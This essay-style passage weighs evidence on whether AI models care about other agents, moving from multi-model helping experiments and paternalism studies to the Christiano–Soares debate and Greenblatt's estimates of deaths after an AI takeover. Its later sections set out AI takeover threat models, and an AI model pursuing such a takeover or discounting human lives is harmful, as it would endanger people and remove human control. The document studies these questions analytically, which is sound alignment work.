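Cassel and colleagues placed five models (Kimi K3, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8) in seven settings where one model could do something for another, for example as its manager, coworker or peer. Claude Opus 4.8 showed apparent regard most often, 38 per cent of the time across settings, against 27 to 32 per cent for the others. The researchers are from Anthropic, which makes Claude, and its fellows program, and Claude models did much of the judging. The judges did not see which model they were judging, and several measures needed no judge, but it would still be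 worth having someone outside the company repeat the work.

In the setting that varied the downside of helping, Claude monitored conversations in which one AI agent insulted another while asking for help with code. Claude could let a conversation continue or step in, and the instructions stated how many other conversations would go unreviewed if it stepped in.

| Conversations left unreviewed | How often Claude stepped in |
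|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 100% |
| 3 | 91.7% |
| 10 | 68.3% |
| 30 | 48.3% |
| 60 | 35.0% |
| 100 | 28.3% |
| 200 | 18.3% |

These figures cover only three of the six conversations in the test. In the other three, Claude stepped in 80 to 100 per cent of the time at every number of unreviewed conversations tested. Across all six, it therefore still stepped in about half the time or more when doing so would leave 200 conversations unreviewed.

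Claude behaved somewhat like Tom, who stops helping as the sacrifice grows. But here helping would have taken time from other conversations, and Claude itself would have lost nothing. A monitor that cared about every agent in the queue would save its time for the others, and so would one that cared about none of them and only wanted to work efficiently. The result therefore shows that Claude weighs one use of its time against another, but not what it would give up for the insulted agent.

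Another experiment varied how much the recipient seemed to need help while keeping what Claude would give up by helping the same. Claude had about 12 minutes left, all of which it needed for its own task, when a message arrived from an agent working on a mathematical proof. Claude replied to at most 1.3 per cent of messages that expressed moderate frustration or less. It replied 94.7 per cent of the time when the agent wrote that it had been stuck for hours and was getting frustrated, and every time the agent sounded exhausted and demoralised.

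Caring about the agents would produce a jump like this once Claude expected a reply to help them enough to be worth sending. None of the messages asked for help, so Claude was not just obeying a request. But the more distressed agents were also further from finishing their proofs, so a helper that only wanted them to achieve their goals would also have had more reason to reply to them.

The models did give up something of their own in a third setting, where two agents shared a pair of processors until a deadline. The helper had six jobs of 18 minutes each, enough to fill all the available time. The recipient had six jobs of 3 minutes each and could run them only if the helper made room. One of the helper's jobs took about as long as all six of the recipient's. On average, Gemini gave up 16 per cent of its jobs, or about one of the six, and Grok gave up 34 per cent, or about two. Cassel and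 colleagues did not vary how much the helper had to give up to make room, so the results show that the models will sacrifice something but not the most they would sacrifice.

### Separating welfare from desires

Young children will override a request without necessarily overriding the desire behind it. Martin and Olson (2013) tested this with three-year-olds in *When kids know better*. The children first handled working and useless versions of everyday objects, such as a fresh marker pen and a dried-up one (Nicholson, *Three-Year-Olds Know Better*). When an adult then asked for the useless version, the children usually handed over the one that worked. But when the broken object would serve an unusual purpose just as well, they gave the adult what she had asked for (BPS Research Digest, 2013). In a further experiment, children warned an adult who was about to use an object that did not suit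 her goal.

Psychologists call this paternalistic helping, but Maria would do the same. An adult who asks for a dried-up pen because she wants to write actually wants a pen that works. The children ignored her literal request to give her what she wanted, so the experiment distinguishes following a request from serving the goal behind it, but doesn't distinguish serving her welfare from serving her desires.

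Martin, Lin and Olson, in *What You Want Versus What's Good for You*, came closer to separating the two. In their study, 100 five-year-olds could give a snack to another child, who wanted chocolate. When chocolate would make him sick, they gave him fruit snacks instead, but if the only alternative was carrots, they gave him the chocolate anyway. According to Victoria University of Wellington's *Little helpers*, Martin thinks children of this age balance what the recipient wants, the consequences and the other help available.

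That is a reasonable reading, but it does not show which aim the children had. Suppose the other child's enjoyment would be 9 for chocolate, 7 for fruit snacks and 2 for carrots, and getting sick from the chocolate would take away 5. Chocolate is then worth 4, less than the fruit snacks and more than the carrots, so a helper that cared about his welfare would choose as the five-year-olds did. But he presumably also wants not to be sick, so a helper that added up everything he wanted would make the same choices. A better test would use something that he knows is bad for him and wants anyway.

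*What Motivates Paternalism?* (Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels, 2020) describes an experiment on money and patience in which 303 adults in Cologne, called *Choice Architects*, decided which options other people, called *Choosers*, could have. In one version, the options were €15 in six months, €2 that day plus €9 in six months, or €4 that day plus €2 in six months. An Architect could withhold any of these as long as she left at least one.

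Ambuehl and colleagues ruled out several explanations for why an Architect would withhold an option from a Chooser. The Architect could write to the Chooser or mark an option as one she advised against, so she did not need to remove it to express an opinion. The Chooser ranked all three options without knowing which were available, then received the available option he had ranked highest, so removing an option could not spare him the effort of resisting it. The Architect's pay did not depend on which options she allowed.

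In the main condition, Architects withheld the least patient option 32.7 per cent of the time, the middle one 11.6 per cent and the most patient one 5.1 per cent. The more money an option cost the Chooser overall, the more likely they were to withhold it. In 65 per cent of the cases where they restricted the choice, they said that doing so made the Chooser better off, and in 26 per cent they said it made the Chooser worse off. Architects therefore thought most of their restrictions helped the Chooser, but they imposed a sizeable minority without believing this.

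The interveners took some account of what Choosers wanted. In one condition, they knew whether the Chooser had described himself as patient or impatient, and whether he was happy with this or often regretted his decisions. They let an impatient Chooser take about €0.31 more on the day if he was happy with his impatience than if he regretted it. Withholding same-day money from someone who regrets taking it may serve his idealized desires. But interveners also withheld it from people who were content with their impatience, which is much more like Tom fitting the rails.

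About 38 per cent of the Architects never withheld anything in the main condition. When Ambuehl and colleagues required everyone to choose a single option for the Chooser, these Architects made judgments similar to the others' about what was good for people. One participant explained, "I will not dictate anyone's choice, even though I have a strong opinion." They deferred to the Chooser, as Maria does, but leaving an option on a screen took no work. Their restraint fits Darwall's idea of respect at least as well as it fits an effort to get people what they want.

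The interveners' ideas of what was good for others resembled their own tastes. Ambuehl and colleagues considered two possible explanations. Someone who gives in to temptation might try to protect others from the same mistake, in which case the least patient Architects should be the strictest. Or someone might want others to live up to her own ideals, in which case the most patient Architects should be the strictest. To test these, they measured each Architect's patience online, three to six days before the main session, by asking whether she would take, for instance, €8 soon or wait up to six months for €10.

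More patient Architects were stricter. Among those who ever withheld an option, the most patient let Choosers take about €1.04 less on the day than the least patient did, out of a largest possible difference of €5. The gap grew to about €1.59 when Architects had to choose an option for the Chooser. Architects were no more lenient when every payment was delayed by a week, which removes the lure of immediate cash, so they were not mainly protecting Choosers from that lure.

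They also misjudged what other people were like. The least patient Architects expected Choosers to take about €1.30 more on the day than the most patient Architects did. This error affected the limits they imposed. Among those who intervened, 29.5 per cent of the most patient quarter underestimated how many people their limits would constrain, compared with 9 per cent of the least patient quarter. A patient Architect could overrule many ordinary people while thinking she was stopping a few reckless ones. Tom should therefore ask himself whether he scored the rails at 8 because of Anna's balance or because he would want rails himself.

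Most of this seems to have come from disapproval rather than a taste for control. In a further condition, Ambuehl and colleagues replaced the later payment with an experimental currency. Its value in euros differed between Choosers, and only the Chooser knew their own rate, so an Architect had no grounds for thinking that a Chooser valued it wrongly. Architects restricted the choice and called the restriction helpful in 11.7 per cent of these rounds, compared with 26 per cent in the main condition.

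The experiment is good evidence of what people do when someone's wishes conflict with their own view of what is good for that person. It is weak evidence of how much they cared. They gave up nothing by overruling the Chooser, so someone with a caring weight of 0.01 could have been as strict as someone with a weight of 1.

The evidence for AI models is much thinner. Cassel and colleagues did not set a recipient's stated wishes against its welfare, but some of their results offer a hint. They asked five models to write experiments that would give another model an impossible task. In 29 per cent of cases, Claude gave the subject a way to leave, which let the subject decide whether to continue. In 21 per cent, it added a distress monitor, which would usually end the session once distress passed some level, without leaving that decision to the subject. Claude used both methods, so its behaviour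 doesn't clearly fit either category. None of the five models ever arranged to ask for the subject's consent beforehand.

A second hint comes from a setting in which Claude controlled a purchasing budget that another agent also needed. Cassel and colleagues varied both the recipient's real model and the model name that Claude saw. Claude gave funds to 55 per cent of recipients named Claude Opus 4.8 and 20.6 per cent of those named GPT-5.5. The real model made almost no difference, even though GPT-5.5 asked for resources less often. A helper guided by what the recipient wanted should have responded more to the requests than to the name. But requests did seem to matter in the setting with shared processors, where Grok recipients seldom asked for time and received the least.

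### Offering a chance to change what the recipient wants

None of these studies gave a helper a clear choice between satisfying someone's desires and replacing those desires. The Architects in Cologne could try to influence Choosers, and some of their messages praised patience as a virtue. But Architects who never withheld an option advised against the impatient options about as much as the other Architects did. Maria would also give Anna her opinion, so giving advice doesn't distinguish Maria from Tom.

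One of Cassel and colleagues' settings offers a loose parallel to changing someone's desires. A model managed another AI agent, the worker, which was fixing a software fault. An automated reviewer made reasonable technical requests but also insulted the worker, at one point calling it "a warm body". The manager could file a complaint about the reviewer's conduct or message the worker. Managers told the worker to ignore the remarks in 40 per cent of cases and comforted it in 33 per cent, but filed a complaint in only 4.4 per cent.

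The models tried to change how the worker reacted to the insults far more often than they tried to stop the insults. This could be kindness, since a complaint might not have helped the worker that night. It could also be a way to keep the worker on task, because 91 per cent of the cases with comforting messages also included advice to ignore the reviewer. Cassel and colleagues had told the worker to report how its treatment affected it, but they did not record whether it wanted comfort, an end to the insults, or neither before the manager stepped in. We therefore cannot tell whether the manager acted on that wish or talked the worker out of it.

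The Cologne experiment could become a proper test if the Architect also decided, before the Chooser ranks his options, whether to show him an emotionally moving film that contains no new information but reliably makes people more patient. An Architect who wanted his life to go well by her standards would show it, while one who was trying to get him what he wanted when he arrived would not. A third version could identify Architects who simply want satisfied Choosers by offering a film that made the Chooser indifferent between the options, and so pleased with any of them.

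### Withdrawing the role

Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.5 comforted the insulted worker in 43 per cent of cases when they were its manager, and supported a struggling agent in 14 per cent when they were its peer. Cassel and colleagues suggest that managing an agent may bring a sense of responsibility for it. If so, these models behave less like Tom, whose concern for Anna does not depend on having a job to do.

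The fall from 43 to 14 per cent is consistent with an effect of the role, but it is weak evidence for one because the two settings differed in much more than the role. The manager had to exchange messages with its worker to get the software fixed, and was instructed to use its judgment to step in and handle the situation. The peer had its own work to do and could learn that the other agent existed only by reading a forum. Claude addressed the other agent in only 32 per cent of the peer sessions. The worker was being insulted, while the other agent in the peer setting was failing at a proof. The measure for managers counted only comfort, while the measure for peers also counted specific praise. Kimi's rate was 34 per cent as manager and 30 per cent as peer, and Grok hardly comforted anyone in either role.

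A smaller experiment kept the task the same and changed only the description of Claude's role. Claude and another agent each ran a software-testing service. Claude held all the computing capacity, which was just enough for its own six batches of tests. By giving up the capacity for one and a half of them, it could clear all twelve of the other agent's batches. Claude's rate of giving rose to about the maximum when the instructions made it responsible for allocating capacity across both services, and fell to about zero when they made it responsible only for its own.

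This is better evidence that a role matters, because what Claude gave up and what the recipient gained stayed the same. If a finished batch is worth the same to both agents, any helper with a caring weight above 1.5/12, or 0.125, should give, whatever its role. Yet Claude started giving after some changes to its instructions and stopped after others. It is less clear on whose behalf Claude was acting, because an agent whose job is to allocate capacity across both services serves its operator by sharing, so it may have shared without any regard for the recipient.

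A comparison between two of the settings supports the same conclusion. In the purchasing setting, a helper could give up one of its six items so that the other agent could buy all eight of its own. Measured in finished tasks, the helper's loss was again 1/8 (0.125) of the other agent's gain. The table shows how often each model gave when the instructions did not specify how to share.

| Model | Gave computing capacity | Gave purchasing funds |
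|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 95% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 88% | 19% |
| Kimi K3 | 98% | 4% |

A single caring weight on the other agent's finished tasks would not explain these differences. The instructions probably explain some of them, since they told the model to complete its assigned task from end to end in the purchasing setting, but to do what the situation called for in the testing setting. Most models stopped helping the recipient once they had a definite duty to somebody else. This comparison is only suggestive, because the settings differed in other ways, such as a written warning that any funds a model gave away would not be available for its own list.

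All of these experiments assigned roles at the start and never took them away, and none let the recipient dismiss the helper. The Choosers in Cologne, for example, had not appointed their Architects and could not remove them. *Children's expectations of paternalistic helping* asked 502 children aged 3 to 12 how they expected classmates, friends and enemies to help one another, which varied how people felt about each other but not their authority.

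The setting with the insulted worker could provide the missing test. Halfway through the job, the operator would give the worker a new manager but leave the old one able to send messages. In some runs, the worker would ask the old manager to stop writing. If the old manager kept consoling the worker after being replaced, its concern would not depend on the role. If it kept writing after the worker asked it to stop, it would probably not be guided by what the worker wanted.

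## Is a very small amount of caring enough?

A helper that cares very little will still help when helping takes almost no effort, so Tom would ring the hospital about Anna's rails at any caring weight above 0.0125. Alignment researchers have asked whether a small amount of caring could save humanity in the same way. If AI systems seized control of the world, they would have enormous resources, and keeping humans alive might take such a small share of those resources that even slight concern would be enough.

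Paul Christiano and Nate Soares argued about this in 2023. Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns against building AI more capable than humans, had written that AI systems would not automatically come to share humane values. Christiano accepted that. But he thought Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky were also claiming that such systems would care so little about people that they would kill everyone and use the atoms for something else, and he objected to this stronger claim.

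### Christiano's argument

In Christiano's sense of "kindness", an agent is kind if it cares whether the weak agents that happen to exist get what they want. He measures its kindness by the share of its resources it would spend on this, and he considers only tiny shares, enough for a trivial effort but not for a real sacrifice. For example, people kill cows when it helps them achieve something else, but he thinks they wouldn't do so for an arbitrarily small gain, because they care a little whether actual cows get what cows want. Someone who only liked the look of cows would be glad to replace them with prettier objects.

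We can set out his argument in six steps:

1. Humans spend more than a millionth of their resources on what weak agents want.
2. Humans are the only highly intelligent minds that anyone has observed.
3. Nobody has shown that AI training is far less likely than human evolution to produce a little of this trait.
4. So nobody should be confident that AI systems would spend less than a trillionth of their resources on it.
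5. A trillionth would be enough to give existing humans a decent future in some form, and with a billionth they probably wouldn't have to die.
6. So nobody should be confident that AI systems would kill everyone after taking over.

Christiano estimated about a 50 per cent chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people, partly because of dangers that a little kindness would not remove, such as war during the takeover. He thought society should try hard to avoid a takeover even if everyone would survive it.

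He gives no figures for the first premise, but it is easy to believe. The world produces roughly $100 trillion in goods and services a year. A millionth of that is $100 million, and animal charities alone surely spend more. However, some of their money pays for things the animals may not want, such as neutering stray cats. The spending is therefore good evidence that humans devote more than a millionth of their resources to weak agents, but weaker evidence that they devote that much to what those agents want.

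The third premise drew most of the early objections. One was that humans think kindness is natural for a mind because they happen to be kind themselves. Christiano replied that this would be a fair criticism of someone who expected AI systems to like art because they liked it themselves, but that any species about to build a powerful AI has reason to ask whether the AI will be kind, whether or not the species is.

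Yudkowsky had listed about ten accidents that made humans kind. For example, humans needed to trade favours, weren't clever enough to keep exact accounts of who owed what, and used empathy to predict one another. Christiano thought the list supported his side. If ten separate factors each add some kindness, other minds will probably have some factors of their own, and the total should vary less than if it depended on one lucky accident. AI systems, for example, learn by imitating people, many of whom are kind, and developers reward them for behaving in ways people like.

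Christiano found one objection compelling. Evolution shaped humans mostly when they were not intelligent enough to notice when kindness put them at a disadvantage, whereas developers keep training AI systems as they become more intelligent. He agreed that enough training on tasks where kindness is a serious disadvantage would eventually remove it, but he doubted that ordinary training works like this. Other people worried that competition between AI systems after a takeover would eliminate those that devoted any resources to humans. A system that cared about humans could respond by securing its own survival first and helping them afterwards, but that would be too late if the competition had already made the Earth uninhabitable.

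All these objections concern the amount of caring. We have only one example of a highly intelligent species, so Christiano seems right that the objections don't justify near-certainty that the amount would be close to zero. They also don't justify much confidence that it would be above a trillionth.

### Soares's objection

Soares granted that if an AI system spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying existing humans' preferences "in precisely the right way", they would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future. He doubted that it would find the right way. He also thought "kindness" too warm a word for the trait that Christiano had defined, so he called it *pseudokindness*. His reply also has several steps:

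1. An agent can satisfy people's desires by granting their wishes, by following what they say or show that they want, or by aiming at their idealized desires.
2. These methods lead to very different futures, and most of them turn out badly for the people concerned.
3. The helper's other values also affect which method it chooses and how it applies it.
4. This is true of humans, so they aren't an example of an agent that simply gives weak agents what they want.
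5. So even an AI system that cared slightly about satisfying human desires would probably not give humans a good future.

Soares expects that if an AI system granted everyone wishes within a small budget, only the most careful and conscientious people would use theirs in ways that left them alive and well. The system would also have to decide what to do about a baby, who has desires but has never expressed one about growing up. Soares accepts that a very capable system could work out what humans would want on reflection, but he doubts that it would care about that rather than one of the many other things that "what humans want" could mean.

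The helper's other values affect how it helps. Soares said he might pay $5 for all fish to have their desires satisfied, but not if the same $5 could satisfy the fish in a way that also led them, eventually, to learn the meaning of friendship. He guessed that humans who met a young alien civilisation would likewise teach it about friendship instead of fulfilling its existing desires. This is much closer to Tom's kind of caring than to Maria's. If Soares is right, the fact that humans care about weak agents does not support Christiano's first premise, because humans care in a different way from the one the premise requires.

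One reader answered that he would decide by imagining himself in the aliens' place. If visitors could teach him to value something he had never heard of, and he would be grateful afterwards, he would be inclined to teach the aliens about friendship. This respects the aliens more than imposing a taste on them would, but it relies on gratitude that the teaching itself produces. Greg would defend talking Anna out of her piano in the same way.

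We can test Soares's point with Anna's scores. Suppose a powerful machine gives her desires a weight of v and can help her with negligible effort. It also likes houses without rugs, and removing hers would be worth k units to it. Bringing back the piano is worth 9v to the machine, while fitting the rails and taking up the rugs is worth 2v + k. It does as she asked only if 7v is greater than k. If v is a millionth, the machine will leave the piano in the garage if removing the rugs is worth more than seven millionths of a unit to it.

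Both options require the same sacrifice from the helper, so the size of that sacrifice doesn't affect this comparison. A very small weight can therefore be enough to make a helper act but not enough to make it do what the recipient wanted. To do that, the weight has to be large compared with the helper's other preferences about the same person. Christiano set aside strong preferences about humans, such as spite, but weak ones can also matter when the caring is this faint.

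According to a comment on Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?*, killing humans would save an advanced civilisation so few resources that even a tiny preference for keeping them alive, or for having them dead, would outweigh the saving. The comment was meant as a reason to take slight caring seriously, but it applies equally to slight preferences for changing people. If leaving humans as they are takes few resources, altering them probably does too.

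### Consulting the recipient

Christiano replied that most people trying to help some creatures would try something else if the creatures hated what was happening. He thought some utilitarians, who try to bring about the greatest total good, might continue even if the recipients considered the help as bad as murder, but that such utilitarians were unusual. Most people would ask the creatures, learn that they did not want to die, and not kill them. A helper would not need a theory of what the creatures would want after ideal reflection, because ordinary respect for their autonomy would be enough.

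The wish to stay alive is simple, widespread and easy to discover. A system that gave any weight to what humans want would probably notice it, whichever method it used to learn what they want. This is a strong reply to the fear that a system that cared only slightly about humans would kill them.

Soares answered that he was mainly imagining creatures whose preferences were not very consistent, and who would agree to each step but end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start, rather than creatures that disliked the help. For example, a machine offers to take away the pain in Anna's hip, and she accepts. It then offers to lift her mood, and later to dull her grief for a friend who has died. By now she is so calm that she sees no harm in losing her love of music, which only makes her restless. The machine has asked her permission each time and she has sincerely agreed, but at the start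 she would have been horrified at the thought of losing her love of music.

A helper could guard against this by describing the likely end point to Anna before it began. But it would have to care what she thought of the whole course, and a helper can ask permission at each step without caring about that. Soares also worried about giving people power before they had the wisdom to use it. Many teenagers hold foolish philosophies, and some might commit themselves to one permanently if they could.

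Another participant asked why a cautious helper wouldn't leave the aliens alone. If he was worried about ruining their lives, he would give them neither power nor wisdom. He also thought that someone who cared about the aliens' desires could care about how they would want to revise those desires. To him, doing right by someone meant doing what that person would mean by "doing right by me". This describes an attractive kind of helper, but it doesn't make AI training more likely to produce one. A helper that prefers to do nothing when unsure already has a particular idea of what it owes others.

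By this stage, Christiano and Soares were partly answering different questions. Christiano was asking whether slight caring would lead to an outcome that people considered as bad as death, while Soares was asking whether it would go well for them by their own standards. Anna's gradual loss of her grief and her music is an objection to a hopeful answer to Soares's question, though she survives.

Soares said the conversation had moved him somewhat towards thinking that an AI system with more or less random goals would keep the existing humans and warp them in some direction it preferred, instead of killing them. He thought Christiano's argument plausibly supported a chance of at least one in a thousand, but did not know where he would end up. He could see how an AI might come to grant wishes within a budget, but remained much more sceptical that it would do right by people in a way they would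 find reasonable.

Both men therefore moved away from treating death as the only alternative to a good outcome, though they still disagreed about how likely it was. Someone who asks only whether the amount of caring is above zero could count a warped humanity as a success.

### Which part of a person to satisfy

Thane Ruthenis, another contributor to these debates, argued that a human is not a single, well-defined agent. Someone who wants to give Anna what she wants could mean any of these:

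- the urges she feels at this moment
- the goals she would state if someone asked her now
- the goals she would write down after an hour's thought and a talk with her friends
- some combination of everything she has learned to value, including things she isn't aware of valuing
- whatever she would conclude after a long process of reflection, which could itself take many forms

An AI system could care about weak agents but identify Anna with a different agent from the one she takes herself to be. Ruthenis imagines a system that extracts people's momentary mental states and fills the universe with copies frozen in bliss. If the system counts only momentary urges as what people want, it has given them exactly what they want.

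Several of these readings agree about a lot. Using Anna's body as raw material would normally go against her urges, her statements and her considered goals, which supports Christiano's view on killing. But the readings differ on freezing her in a happy moment, so their agreement offers less protection than it first seems to.

Ruthenis also argued that an AI might take its idea of niceness apart and rebuild it. Someone who loved their country's culture and could rewrite every detail of it would keep what they loved and improve the rest, and others who loved the same culture might find the result abhorrent. People who love dogs might likewise make them prettier, tidier and more obedient until little of the original animal was left.

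Ruthenis thought people's love for their friends was an exception, since few would want to rebuild a friend to suit their own taste. In his view, this sort of caring took thousands of years to develop, during which people who were cared for badly complained and often had the power to make their carers change. He thought a medieval man with superhuman powers would probably make his loved ones miserable. He did not expect any known method of training AI to provide as much detailed correction.

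If he is right, Christiano's ordinary helper consults people partly because people have long been able to insist on being consulted, which a weak recipient cannot do. People are also kind to some who could never insist, such as infants and animals, so the habit can continue without the pressure that created it. But extending an existing habit to the powerless was probably easier than learning it from them would be.

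Another participant thought the idea of kindness to existing weak agents would stop making sense to an AI that reflected on it. A kind system might see no reason to favour the humans who happen to be alive over all the minds that could exist. He compared this to a modern person who no longer makes offerings to the gods and thinks he understands the world better, not that he has become less considerate. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, took this to imply that humans who thought for long enough would let existing people die to use the resources for something better. He found that implausible, especially where those people wanted to live. A helper guided by actual desires has more reason to treat existing and possible people differently than one that adds up welfare, because existing people can object to being replaced, while merely possible people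 can't object to never existing.

### One preference among many

Yudkowsky and Soares later returned to the subject in *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept, for the sake of argument, that an AI might pick up a weak preference for "free people getting what they want". Even with millions or billions of other preferences, it might spend a millionth or a billionth of the universe's resources on this one. They doubt that even this would turn out well.

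They distinguish loading only some human values into an AI from loading all of them with a low weight. An AI that had all of them at a low weight would know what a good future for humanity was, and would eventually provide a small one after satisfying its stronger desires. An AI that had only some of them might lack something essential. In their example, an AI shares every human value except the love of novelty, and repeats the same "best" day for ever. They don't expect this to happen, since anyone able to load all the other values could presumably load novelty too. The example shows only that a helper can be nearly right about what is good for people and still give them an awful life.

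Preferences also interact. People who want to preserve nature might still remove the mosquitoes that kill children and the larvae that eat animals alive, if they could. An AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to change some things about them too. This is the earlier comparison between 7v and k on a larger scale.

The supplement lists several ways in which an AI could give people what they want and still ruin their future.

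| What the AI does | What happens |
|---|---|
| Grants any wish, without safeguards | Humanity dies the first time someone wishes for its destruction |
| Separates people and grants each of them limited wishes | All but the most careful ruin their minds or lives |
| Satisfies every apparent desire in a small habitable world | Spite and vengeance fill the world with cruelty |
| Governs by the values of the 2020s | People remain bound by those values long after they have outgrown them |
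| Lets people change, but steers the change | People become what the AI prefers |
| Counts nearly all living things equally as "people" | Nematodes, the most numerous animals, get a paradise |

Only the last row is about whose desires count. In the other rows, the recipients are human, and the rows differ in which human desires the AI follows, when, and with what protection. More resources would not help with any of these problems. If the AI used a tenth of the universe to grant wishes without safeguards, the first wish for humanity's destruction would still destroy humanity.

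Yudkowsky and Soares say these are examples, not predictions, and a long list of bad possibilities does not show that they are likely. Christiano had already complained that talk of a narrow target misrepresents how values work. AI training does not draw at random from everything "helping people" could mean, because the texts that models learn from are full of people who ask before helping and stop when told to. But a system can fully understand this practice without wanting to follow it, and the two sides disagree about how training turns understanding into wanting.

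In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that developers need not list every human value. In theory, developers could build an AI that did what people meant by pointing it at humanity and whatever humanity was trying to do. Yudkowsky and Soares think this would be easier than solving moral philosophy but still far beyond current methods, because it depends on the right idea of "humanity" and of "trying". They put more weight on an AI's willingness to let people correct it. Anna would benefit more from a helper she could stop than from one that guessed her wishes almost perfectly but took no further instructions.

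### Niceness as leaving room for others

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks what human niceness is, leaving aside whether AI systems will have it. He argues that it must be more than a preference for good outcomes. A utilitarian who wants as much pleasure as possible could always find a more efficient use for the atoms in a human body, just as a paperclip maximizer could. If people are nicer than that, the reason must be something other than better preferences about what the universe should contain.

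Carlsmith takes a case from Yudkowsky, who asked an interviewer to imagine being trapped inside a computer run by extremely slow aliens. The prisoner could escape and kill them all before they noticed. A nice prisoner would not, even though the aliens want a very different world from the one he wants. Carlsmith thinks this is because a nice person responds directly to other agents' preferences. The aliens don't want to die, and that by itself gives the prisoner a reason not to kill them, although other reasons can outweigh it.

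Niceness also involves respect for boundaries. Carlsmith imagines a group of people who are honest, kind and law-abiding, and who spend their spare money on making paperclips and stacking them in their garages. A liberal society would leave them to it, even if their neighbours thought it a waste. He calls preferences about what others do within the space that is properly theirs *meddling preferences*. Carlsmith thinks that someone who came across a peaceful civilisation that made only paperclips, and where nobody was suffering, should probably leave it mostly alone. He also thinks people should help such agents, on the agents' own terms, when helping takes little effort and few resources.

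A helper like this differs from both Tom and a machine that maximises the satisfaction of Anna's desires. It would fetch the piano if that took little effort, and it would tell her about the rugs, but it would not take them up while she was in hospital, because the house is hers. This would be true even if its taste for bare floors were worth much more than 7v, because it rules out options that cross her boundaries before it adds up the scores. If its respect for boundaries were firm, a small weight on her desires would be enough to make it help when helping took little effort.

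One participant in the earlier debate had suggested something similar for AI. He thought that, as a first approximation, pseudokindness could mean strict non-interference, where the AI gives humans and their surroundings some share of resources and lets them carry on. This would avoid long chains of tempting offers, but it would not help people who wanted a cure for a disease or who were already on course to destroy themselves.

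An AI that respects boundaries must also recognize the right ones. If it did not regard the Earth, or a human body, as belonging to anyone, it could use both without breaking its own rules. Carlsmith grants that it is hard to say when something comes to belong to someone, and that people need specific human values to draw the lines. He does not claim that other minds would draw them in the same places. His account therefore supports Christiano's picture of how decent people help, but it does not rule out Soares's doubt that an AI would be decent in that way.

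Carlsmith also distinguishes killing people from outcompeting them. If his paperclip enthusiasts lawfully became the most powerful group and turned most of the galaxies into paperclips, everyone else might still live happily in very large backyards. He would consider that a catastrophic waste, but a different wrong from killing people and taking their things. The supplement contains a similar judgment about humanity living in a terrarium while an AI uses the rest of the universe. So even if a billionth is enough for survival, it may be far too little to give people what they could otherwise have had.

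### What keeping people alive would cost

The most detailed later defence of slight caring is Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published by Redwood Research in 2025. He calls his notes low-effort and very speculative. He assumes that AI systems with effectively all the power would expand their industry until it killed everyone, unless they had some motive to prevent that. He thinks protecting people would probably delay the expansion by less than a month, and that the systems would lose well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. Scanning people's brains and running the copies on computers might use only about a trillionth.

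Greenblatt puts the chance that the systems would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive at about 85 per cent, and the chance that such a motive would not be enough at about 20 per cent. The chance that a small motive exists and is enough is therefore 0.85 × 0.8, or roughly 70 per cent. The motive could fail because the systems were impatient, were racing one another, or never got round to such a minor priority. They might spare people out of concern for them, or because they expected someone else, such as an alien civilisation, to reward them for it. Greenblatt thinks trade of this sort matters somewhat more than kindness.

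After adding deaths from the takeover itself and from systems that actively wanted to kill people, he estimates that if AI takes over, there is a 25 per cent chance of human extinction and about half of all people would die on average. A reader who followed the same reasoning put the chance that the systems would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15 per cent, and the chance that they would care because of training at only about 1 per cent.

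The reader's example of that unlikely case also shows that a small amount of caring could be narrow. In it, an AI loses 1 unit for each living human it kills. It gains 1,000 units for every star it uses itself and 10 for every star it gives to humans. It would give up some growth to avoid killing 8 billion people, but it would never give them a star. It cares that people don't die, but hardly cares what they want.

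The example also shows why a small share of an AI's resources can still be worth more to it than saving humanity. This AI would lose 8 billion units of value by killing everyone, which is what it gains from 8 million stars. Another critic of Greenblatt's estimate supposed that saving the Earth would mean giving up one galaxy out of a billion. A galaxy has about a hundred billion stars, so this AI would let everyone die. Even a trillionth of the total would be 100 million stars, still more than 8 million. Tom's phone call was different, because he gave up little compared with the good it did Anna.

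The critic argued by analogy that someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 per cent of his fruit budget on apples. Greenblatt replied that he meant a different sort of caring, in which an agent will spend a billionth of its resources on something even if the agent turns out to be far richer than it expected. He pointed out that even fairly utilitarian people would not kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy.

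Another objection, raised in the discussion of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, was that people spend fixed shares of their resources because they respond poorly to large numbers, and that a superhuman mind would not have this weakness. Greenblatt answered that an advanced system's preferences need not grow in proportion to its resources, or concern only the final arrangement of matter. His answer seems reasonable, since a helper whose welfare grows with the logarithm of its resources gives away the same share however rich it is. But the argument that slight caring is enough then depends on the shape of an AI's preferences as well as their strength, and nobody knows what shape training would produce.

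In his reply to Greenblatt, Soares still focused on what an AI would care about. He expected any weak preferences about humans to become distorted, and doubted that existing people would best satisfy them. Greenblatt's estimate accounts for part of this worry, because he counts people as dead if an AI changes them into someone very different without their informed consent. Anna would not count as dead under this definition after the series of small changes she agreed to, unless her consent was badly informed.

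In 2026 John Clark Levin criticised Greenblatt's estimate on other grounds. If AI takes over, he expects about 89 per cent of people to die, against Greenblatt's 50. He thinks there would be either relatively few deaths or extinction, because humans would fight back and so would seldom die just as a side effect of industrial growth. He also suspects that some misaligned systems would not calmly weigh the resources needed to spare people against a fraction of the galaxies. A discovery in physics, for example, might overturn a system's understanding of the world and lead it to kill everyone even at great risk to itself. The disagreement is mostly about conflict and irrational behaviour, and more caring at the trillionth level or a better idea of what people want would do little to prevent either.

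Even if a small motive were enough, people would still need to know what it was a motive for. Greenblatt notes that an AI might boil the oceans and destroy the living world while keeping everyone safe in shelters. Preserving the Earth would take more resources than building shelters, but he thinks it would probably still take less than a billionth of what the AI had. An AI that cared only whether people were alive would have no reason to use the extra resources. One that cared what people wanted would have to ask them, and most would presumably prefer to stay in their homes.
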